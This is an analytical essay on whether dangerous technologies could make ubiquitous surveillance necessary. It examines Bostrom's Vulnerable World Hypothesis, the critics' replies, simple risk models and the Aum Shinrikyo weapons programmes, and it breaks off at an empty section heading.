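# Do some dangerous technologies make ubiquitous surveillance necessary? The argument and the decentralist reply

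## The question and the concepts it depends on

Ubiquitous surveillance is the continuous monitoring of everyone, including people suspected of nothing. Most debates about it weigh privacy against ordinary crime and terrorism. A newer argument is that if some invention let almost anyone cause mass death, finding the culprits afterwards would be of little use, and a society might survive only by watching everyone all the time and making sure that every other country did the same. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known version of this argument. The computer scientist Bill Joy had raised the underlying worry in a magazine essay in 2000, and the astronomer Martin Rees made it a theme of a book in 2003. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of this worry but rejects the proposed remedy in favor of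 an alternative he calls d/acc.

Bostrom introduces the problem by imagining a change to the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to make. That difficulty helps explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

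Secrecy, the obvious thing to try, would not work. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein reach President Roosevelt, as they did in fact, and the government bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. It cannot explain the ban. The physicists it has put out of work will try to guess the reason, and some will guess right. The secret gets out if just one of them reveals it to impress a colleague or because he thinks the ban is wrong. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway.

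The government could try to restrict the ingredients. Metal is everywhere, and a modern society cannot do without it. Glass is a better target, and the public might well agree to give up its windows after a few cities had been destroyed, but shards would lie about the countryside for years, and some people would have hidden batteries before the police could confiscate them. The remaining option is to control people through execution on the spot for possession, paid informers, police raids on homes, and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb any more, and the surviving knowledge of how to build one still threatens whatever civilization comes next.

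Nobody thinks that glass and batteries will do this. The story is useful because it removes the scarce ingredient that states can guard, which shows how little else there was to rely on. Bostrom generalises it by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, others have been various shades of grey, and none have been black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck rather than care. He also admits that the image misleads in one respect, since researchers often have some idea of what they are about to find, and he suggests imagining balls whose texture hints at their colour.

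### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is, roughly, that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is the claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

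Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the influenza of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and most of that loss was recovered before the decade ended. The threshold is therefore far above anything in modern history but well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know whether leaving the world order as it is would turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent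 the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, with three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

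Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder don't prevent every one. Societies can tolerate this because a murderer usually kills very few people, but the same failure rate would be disastrous if each murderer could destroy a city.

### Four types of vulnerability

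A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization with it. The model case is easy nukes. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the case would qualify. If the same work produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, the case would qualify, because one success anywhere would be enough. About 1,200 attacks that killed a million people each would reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, as would a single attack with a deadly enough pathogen.

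In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers acquired missile submarines that the other side could not expect to find and sink in time, so neither could count on escaping retaliation if it struck first. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have suffered fairly little damage. Even if neither side was mad or unusually aggressive, each would then have had good reason to fear that the other was about to fire.

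In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. In the hypothetical case of "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so ordinary driving, farming and power generation heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

Type-0 covers accidents in which well-meaning people use a technology that carries a hidden risk, and the harm occurs. They would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and judged its probability negligible, but analyses can contain mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6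 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

The case for surveillance rests almost entirely on Type-1 technologies. A state that controls its own citizens perfectly is no safer from another state's first strike, and Bostrom adds that strong domestic control may have made past wars bloodier by helping governments to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a regulator can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. In a Type-0 accident there is no plot to uncover. A Type-1 technology, by contrast, could be used by unknown individuals who might live anywhere, and each act would be so destructive that missing even a few could be intolerable. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, such as an invention that lets criminal organisations grow beyond a state's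 power to suppress them.

### Prevention, deterrence and investigation

Police mostly investigate crimes after they happen, and courts then punish the offenders. This protects the public indirectly, by locking up people who might offend again and by deterring others. Locking up the offender achieves little when the first offence is the catastrophe. Deterrence works only on people who care enough about what happens to them, and the apocalyptic residual consists of people who do not. Bostrom points out that deterrence would therefore be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. The record of nuclear deterrence between states offers little reassurance, since it involves a handful of governments that are easy to locate and have a great deal to lose.

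Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He gives no data for that rate. He reasons that a large enough population contains somebody willing to do almost anything, however self-defeating. The motive could be ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, greed (as part of an extortion plot) or curiosity about what would happen. He also thinks a first attack would give other people the idea. He can also point to organised groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and which he thinks would probably have used them.

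The missing data matter more for some technologies than for others. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it makes little difference whether the residual is 8,000 people or 80. But if devastation would take hundreds of attackers, each acting alone, the world might be vulnerable with a residual of 8,000 and not with one of 80.

Preventive policing, in Bostrom's sense, means intercepting people before they carry out a prohibited act, with near-perfect reliability, including people whom no threat can deter. Ordinary crime prevention attempts far less. An officer who must step in before the act needs to know about the preparations, and if the attacker could be anyone, the officer cannot know in advance whose preparations to look for. That is how the argument gets from preventive policing to ubiquitous surveillance. It supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone abhors,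 so a government could not use it to justify policing opinions or petty offences. Whether a system with that much reach would stay within those bounds is a separate question.

### Offence, defence and d/acc

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack with current technology compared with how easy it is to protect against attack. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes shifting it towards defence. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filtration and computer security, ahead of harmful ones, without giving central authorities more power. Buterin quotes Bostrom's picture of a fully monitored population as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid, because he thinks the centre is often itself the source of the risk. Bostrom also favours developing protective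 technologies sooner, and he considers a vulnerability closed once a reasonably affordable technology can keep the damage acceptable. But he doubts that such a technology will always exist, and notes that there may be none against nuclear explosions. If a defence worked well enough, the world would no longer be vulnerable, in the VWH's sense, to the technology it protects against, and nobody would need to change the political order to stabilize the world. But the hypothesis requires only a period of vulnerability, so the defence has to arrive before the weapon or very soon after it.

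### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. This is a fairly safe position, because the hypothesis concerns some point in an indefinite future and no run of harmless inventions could refute it. He is also cautious about policy. He concludes that the VWH gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but he declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

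The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noticed that many people in the technology industry were making a stronger claim than Bostrom's, that things like guns, germs and computer hacking already let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments. Sandberg looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear weapon is only about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams, so he found no strong trend in the damage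 that small actors can do.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of a flat assertion from Kelly and a social-media post from Sandberg. But Hanson's demand for data is fair. A record that shows no trend cannot rule out a black ball in the urn, because a black ball would be a break with the record, but it does count against the claim that the world has been sliding towards one for decades. Hanson also objects to the method. He argues that extreme and unlikely scenarios that favour more governance are very hard to weigh against those that favour less, and he thinks that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for its unfamiliar harms.

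## The argument that only preventive policing gives general protection

Bostrom argues for surveillance by elimination. He considers ways people might protect a vulnerable world and argues that most of them would fail against some possible technologies. He does not number his premises, but his argument about Type-1 technologies, which would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, is roughly as follows.

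1. If technological development continues, somebody may at some point discover a Type-1 technology.
2. To survive the discovery, people would have to halt or redirect technological development, change the motives of potential attackers, keep information or materials from them, deter them, take more care over research, or stop them before they act.
3. Everything on this list except the last fails against some possible Type-1 technologies.
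4. States that monitored everyone continuously could stop attackers across much of the range.
5. Such a system would take years to build, and the warning might last only days.
6. There is therefore a reason to build it before any particular threat is visible.

### Halting or redirecting technology

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology, along with machines, so halting technological development would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he thinks it makes sense to give up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that yields bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant removes a barrier to proliferation, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear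 power would make up for that.

His broader rule, the principle of differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower it. The rule can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. A defence is most valuable if it exists before the weapon does, and otherwise the sooner it follows the better. He also answers scientists who say that somebody else would make the discovery anyway. He replies that their work would be a waste of effort if it didn't change the date, and that if it brings the discovery forward by even a month, the weapon may exist for an extra month without a defence.

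The principle isn't a general solution, because for some weapons it only delays the danger. An adequate defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or attack may keep its advantage however far technology advances.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think that researchers on existential risk dismiss outright bans too quickly. They argue that nobody has properly explained why speeding up some technologies and slowing others should be easier or more effective than a ban. Their example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. This counts against the idea that states always build whatever gives them an advantage. It is weaker against Bostrom, who rejects only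 a general halt and would happily give up particular technologies. The example also concerns a government programme, and a treaty between governments does much less to stop an individual from making something at home.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the picture of invention as a blind draw from an urn. He would rather identify dangerous technologies in advance than wait for one to appear and then police the people who might use it. Researchers could map possible technologies and what each depends on, much like the "tech trees" of strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches so that people could avoid developing them. He answers the remark that giving up technology in general looks unpromising by comparing it to repairing a car. Repair in general also looks unpromising to someone facing tens of thousands of parts without knowing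 what they do, but a good mechanic manages because he has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

Ćirković expects the objection that technology is too complex to map. He recalls things wrongly declared impossible, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever establish the chemical composition of distant stars, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, though he grants that this doesn't show the problem can be solved. The analogy with a mechanic is weak in one respect, because a mechanic's map comes from many similar cars that have already broken down, and nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that don't exist yet. A detailed map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can add to the danger by producing such information. Somebody would still have to keep every laboratory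 in the world away from the branches marked on the map. But watching laboratories is a much smaller task than watching everybody, so even a partial map could shorten the list of technologies that seem to require universal surveillance.

### Changing people's motives

A government might instead try to shrink the apocalyptic residual, but Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

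This is because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, and so how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely death tolls per attacker. Reaching his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would then take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively. If the residual numbers 8,000 and all of them are able to attack, halving it leaves 4,000, which is more than enough in all five cases.

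The figure of 5 to 10 per cent comes from spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale instead of over five separate cases. Let R be the size of the residual and K the number of attackers that devastation would require. A Type-1 technology is one for which the existing residual suffices, so K lies somewhere between 1 and R. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if K happens to fall between R/2 and R, and the chance of that is

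log 2 / log R

This is about 7.7 per cent if R is 8,000, 10 per cent if R is 1,000, and 5 per cent if R is a million. Bostrom gives only the estimate and the assumption behind it, but this simple reconstruction reproduces his range. By the same calculation, to halve the risk, a government would have to reduce the residual from 8,000 people to about 90.

The result depends on the assumption. If every plausible weapon required at least 1,000 attackers, halving a residual of 8,000 would cut the risk by a third. The calculation also leaves out how many people die once the threshold is crossed. If each attacker killed a million people, 8,000 attackers would kill everyone and 4,000 would kill half of humanity. Halving the residual would then save four billion lives, but the calculation would show no improvement.

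Bostrom accepts that motives matter more while a technology is new. For several years, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then keep it away from destructive people while governments prepared a more lasting solution.

A more basic objection is that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe for its own sake. Most terrorists have other goals, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Governments can't bargain with a cult that wants to end the world, but such cults are small and may not be very competent. People already have the means to do terrible damage, and some want to, yet none has caused a global catastrophe. This is decent evidence that people who want to cause one rarely have the skill. It is weaker evidence about a Type-1 technology, which by definition requires little skill.

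Ćirković points out that the membership of the residual can change. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of people, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that crept towards totalitarianism could likewise produce more of the people it was meant to catch. Ćirković bases the idea mainly on the novel, with some support from scholars of totalitarian movements, and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The logarithmic arithmetic also weakens his argument, because if halving the residual lowers the risk only a little, doubling it should raise the risk only a little. The effect would be more serious if the police missed a steady share of attackers, since every addition to the residual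 would then mean more successful attacks.

### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario shows how secrecy could fail, and he adds that existing institutions are badly suited to keeping dangerous discoveries secret. States mostly design their secrecy rules to protect military and intelligence secrets or to spare officials embarrassment, and seldom to control scientific ideas. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a 1946 American law makes all information about their design secret, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. Scientists have occasionally tried to censor themselves, but when some proposed withholding results on bird flu, the public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. If one journal refuses a paper, its author can also send it to another or post it online.

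Restricting materials works well against some threats, but it fails if industry needs the ingredients in too many places, or if everyone already has them by the time someone discovers how to misuse them. Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them.

More caution in research does not stop a malicious person who already has a Type-1 technology. It could help prevent Type-0 accidents, but only if no careless laboratory later does the same research. A risk assessment lowers the risk only if someone acts on it.

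### The High-tech Panopticon

The remaining option is to stop people before they act. Bostrom illustrates it with a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon, a name that refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other features of the situation. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors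 of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The scenario includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly selected citizens look at an anonymous version of each suspicious feed, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten vote for further investigation. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would record everything he typed and everything on his screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. He thinks the system may soon be affordable.

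Whether the police could stop an attack would depend on how long the preparations took, whether anyone could see them, and whether they looked different from harmless activities. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state could handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range by making full use of existing technology. That claim doesn't cover the whole range. If someone could assemble the weapon in a minute from kitchen goods, an officer would hardly have time to respond.

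A society without universal monitoring might resort to other extreme measures. It could imprison anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In milder versions, the state would just keep suspects away from the necessary equipment, or require tags only for people on a long list of suspects.

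### Why the system might have to come before the threat

Bostrom argues against waiting until a real black ball comes into view, which someone could prefer even after accepting all this, because the warning might be too short. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger seeking readers might post a clever way for anybody to use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have days or even hours to act, whereas a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support.

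He also doubts that a visible danger would make states act in time. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that a nuclear war could break out by accident, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He considers a compromise in which a state builds the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaves most of it unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government switches the system on.

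Without this premise, the VWH would support research and contingency plans, but nobody would need to install the cameras yet. The evidence for the premise is slight, since the blogger is imaginary. In the real nuclear case, twelve years passed between Szilard's idea in 1933 and the first explosion in 1945. A technology simple enough to count as Type-1 would probably take less time, but we can only guess how much less.

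Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias bears most directly on this step. He worries that designing policy around extreme scenarios produces bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. He also suspects that existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, and mentions policymakers' poor response to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving governance, so that people could have more of its benefits without the harms.

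The best answer is that waiting is also dangerous. A government that builds a surveillance system in a panic will probably build a worse one, and Bostrom suggests that a well-intentioned project in calmer times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing the worse system from being built. But this assumes that institutions can design and run such a project well, and Hanson argues that they have a poor record with extreme scenarios.

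### How much rests on the word "general"

Each alternative fails in the argument because some possible technology would defeat it. Control of materials, for example, would not stop a weapon made from glass and batteries, though it has helped to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. This shows that no single alternative covers every possible technology, but not that any actual technology requires universal surveillance or that several partial measures would fail together. Screening, control of materials and better defences might together deal with every dangerous technology that people actually invent.

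Bostrom also judges surveillance more leniently than the alternatives. He rejects them as general solutions because each leaves gaps, but surveillance leaves gaps too. He claims only that surveillance combined with effective global governance would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

Some dangers involve no attacker. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), which Ćirković lists among earlier responses to Bostrom, is about complexity and fragility as sources of systemic risk. If a complex society broke down without anyone intending it, there would be no plot for a freedom officer to interrupt. A defender of Bostrom could reply that he never offers surveillance as a cure for every kind of catastrophe.

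Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, above all in biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to check their customers, and extend background checks in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that synthesis machines would not have to be sold to everybody. He would also strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, protect whistleblowers better, and ask funding bodies to consider whether a line of research might help future bioterrorists. He does not stop there because such measures cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

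This makes the case for the Panopticon strongest where the threat is least specific. Once people can name a dangerous technology, they can look for an ingredient, machine or skill it depends on, and may be able to control that instead of watching everyone. Universal surveillance is mainly useful against technologies that nobody has foreseen, or that turn out not to be controllable in this way.

### Does Bostrom advocate surveillance?

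Oxford University's student newspaper, Cherwell, covered Bostrom's talk at the TED conference in Vancouver in an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The article reported that he suggested "we implement" a system of freedom tags. But Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two weaknesses in the world order and describes what a general ability to protect against black balls would require. The article also quotes him as conceding "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

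Bostrom writes in the paper that he will say almost nothing about the potential downsides of surveillance, partly because they are already well known, and that readers should not take this to mean the objections are weak. He does mention several, including that surveillance could help despots and put pressure on people with unpopular beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to existential risk, which they trace to Bostrom's early work, promotes dangerous ways to reduce risk. Their example is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which they describe as an argument that extreme surveillance and policing are needed. Other readers called this uncharitable, since Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. The critics answered that what matters is how people will receive the idea. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal,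 with a box of policy implications at the top, and had given turnkey totalitarianism a central place in public interviews. Ćirković dislikes the proposed remedies but sides with Bostrom on how to read the paper, which he takes to support such measures only in proportion to the size of the threat.

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon, as his defenders rightly say, but he is not neutral either. He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis should make people view stronger surveillance more favourably than they otherwise would, and he advises anyone who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change there may be the only general protection. Critics fairly object to his emphasis. He describes the Panopticon in vivid detail and gives its dangers much less space, so a reader in government could easily remember the surveillance tags and forget the disclaimers.

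## Which properties of a technology make monitoring people seem unavoidable

We can't tell from a technology's price and destructive power alone whether watching everyone is the only way a society could protect itself. Petrol is cheap and easy to buy, and it can kill a building full of people, yet nobody proposes to film the whole population because of it. An arsonist usually harms few people at a time, and fire brigades put most fires out.

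### The capability profile

A fuller description, or capability profile, covers eight properties. The first is the loss from each successful attack. The skill and money an attack requires, and how common its ingredients are, determine how many people could carry it out. The police's chances of stopping an attack depend on how visible the preparations are, how closely they resemble innocent work, and how much time passes between the decision and the attack. The last two properties are whether the threat of punishment would deter attackers and whether anyone can limit the damage once an attack has begun.

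Monitoring works best against preparations that are hidden but unmistakable once seen, such as building a bomb in a cellar. It works much less well against preparations that look like ordinary work. A camera above a laboratory bench can record every movement of someone growing bacteria, but the recording may look the same whether she is making a vaccine or a weapon. Officers must therefore either ignore most of what they see or investigate many innocent people.

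Deterrence depends on the weapon as well as on the attacker's psychology. Investigators can trace a missile to its launch site, but they may never learn who released a virus. A weapon that only a large organisation can build requires the work of people with families and careers, some of whom may have second thoughts.

Contagion can make a weapon's damage both worse and easier to limit. Nerve gas acts before doctors can do much, but its victims do not infect others. A contagious disease may spread for months, which makes it far more dangerous but also gives people time to isolate themselves and develop a vaccine.

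### A rough formula for expected harm

As an illustration, the expected harm in a year is

Expected harm = N × w × s × (1 − d) × L

Here N is the number of people able to attack, w is the share of them who are willing, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody intervenes, d is the share of attempts that the police intercept, and L is the loss from each success. For simplicity, each willing person makes one attempt a year.

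Nobody has measured most of these quantities for any weapon, so the formula is better for comparing protections than for predicting deaths. Secrecy and controls on materials reduce N. Deterrence, negotiation and vetting people for sensitive jobs reduce w. Secure software and vaccines given in advance reduce s by making attempts fail. Quarantines and hospitals reduce L. Surveillance works mainly by raising d, although fear of being watched might also reduce w.

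Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people could use some weapon, and that one in a million of those would. That makes 80 attackers. If each tries once a year and succeeds unless stopped, there will be 8,000 attempts in a century. To limit successes to one a century, the police would have to stop 7,999 of them, or about 99.99 per cent.

The requirement changes a great deal with the assumptions:

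| Change to the example | Successes per century if nobody intervened | Share the police must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 99.99% |
| Only one attempt in ten would work | 800 | 99.9% |
| One capable person in 100 million is willing | 80 | 98.75% |
| One capable person in a billion is willing | 8 | 87.5% |
| Only 10,000 people are capable | 1 | 0% |

A government could also get from 8,000 successes to eight by cutting N, w and s by 90 per cent each. None of these cuts would be enough alone, but together they would prevent as many successes as intercepting 99.9 per cent of attackers. The argument by elimination tests each alternative separately, so it can miss a combination like this.

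The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because police who caught nearly every attacker would have nearly all 80 in prison after the first year. If two new attackers then appeared each year, there would be about 280 attempts in a century, and the police would need to stop about 99.6 per cent of them. But the example also treats interception as a fixed average, which is too optimistic. If one attacker found a way past the cameras and published it, all the others could use it.

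One success a century may also be far too many. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a simple formula for a civilization that any one of N independent people could end. If each has a probability p of doing so in any year, the chance that the civilization survives for y years is

(1 − p)^(N × y)

If 80 attackers each have a one-in-8,000 chance of success every year, the civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and an even chance of lasting 69 years. Raising the chance of surviving a century to 99 per cent would require the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

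*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies similar reasoning to real data. Its model has one parameter for the lethality of a civilization's biotechnology and another for its psychology and social conditions. The model uses data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to inform the biological parameter. It estimates humanity's median survival time at decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. But the PubMed data can at best indicate how many people have relevant skills. The prediction depends just as much on how many of them would use those skills to kill, which the data can't show.

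### "Moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom"

Bostrom compares two scenarios, "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom". In both, five semi-skilled people can make the weapon in a year, a bulky bomb in the first and a single-release pathogen in the second. The scenarios differ almost entirely in L, and Bostrom thinks the second would probably destroy civilization within a few years under the present world order.

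Suppose that each year ten teams tried to build the bomb and ten tried to make the pathogen, and that the police stopped nine of each. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, the bombs would kill five million people in a century. Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 24,000 such bombs. The one pathogen team that the police missed in the first year would be enough to reach the threshold.

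But in both scenarios the police have a year to find five people, any of whom might inform on the others. The five also need equipment and a place to work. The huge loss in the bio-doom case means that protection must be extremely reliable. Whether that requires universal surveillance depends on the technology's other properties. If the team needed a rare machine, for example, the police could watch the machines instead of everyone.

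The number of people needed for each attack also matters. Devastating civilization with easy nukes might take hundreds of bombers, but Bostrom points out that they would not have to coordinate, or even know of one another. A weapon that takes five people to make requires five who will work together. If one person in a million was willing and teams formed at random, five willing people would almost never end up together, but a cult can recruit followers and then lead them towards violence.

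### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main real-world test of these ideas. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes. The research included interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by the arms-control scholar Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project.

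Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The cult seems to have turned to attacks after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, and a lawyer, his wife and their baby son.

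About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. This complicates the formula, which treats ability and willingness as traits of the same person. A few willing leaders may be able to use the skills of people who would never knowingly help kill anyone.

Aum had money and some expertise. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. In 1990 the cult produced perhaps 450 tonnes of a liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed large amounts from trucks near the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Apparently nobody fell ill. One member had nearly drowned in a fermenting tank without showing any sign of poisoning. In 1993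 the cult sprayed tonnes of an anthrax culture, but it used a vaccine strain and, as far as is known, harmed nobody.

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that Aum never obtained a dangerous strain, but he adds that the group would probably have failed at later stages anyway. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

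The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent the cult had made, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the launch of his report that an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The police did not stop the cult's biological attacks, and Tokyo survived them because s in the formula was close to zero.

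The police could have learned a great deal about Aum before the subway attack. They arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. When neighbours complained of a foul smell during the anthrax spraying, officers took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that fleeing members, parents' groups and journalists had also complained, and that front companies had made suspicious chemical purchases. Once thousands of officers were investigating, the evidence quickly led them to Aum.

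This counts against the idea that only ubiquitous surveillance could have exposed the plot. Ordinary detectives would have had plenty of leads if they had followed up the complaints. But Aum was unusually conspicuous, and a small group that bought little and upset no neighbours would have left fewer traces.

Aum's failure with biological weapons is also only partly reassuring. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* takes it as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people often claim. Bleek largely agrees, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and notes that Aum did not give up after repeated failures. The case shows how hard the work was for one badly run group in the early 1990s, but it is much weaker evidence about what a careful group could do with modern tools.

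### How many people would do it?

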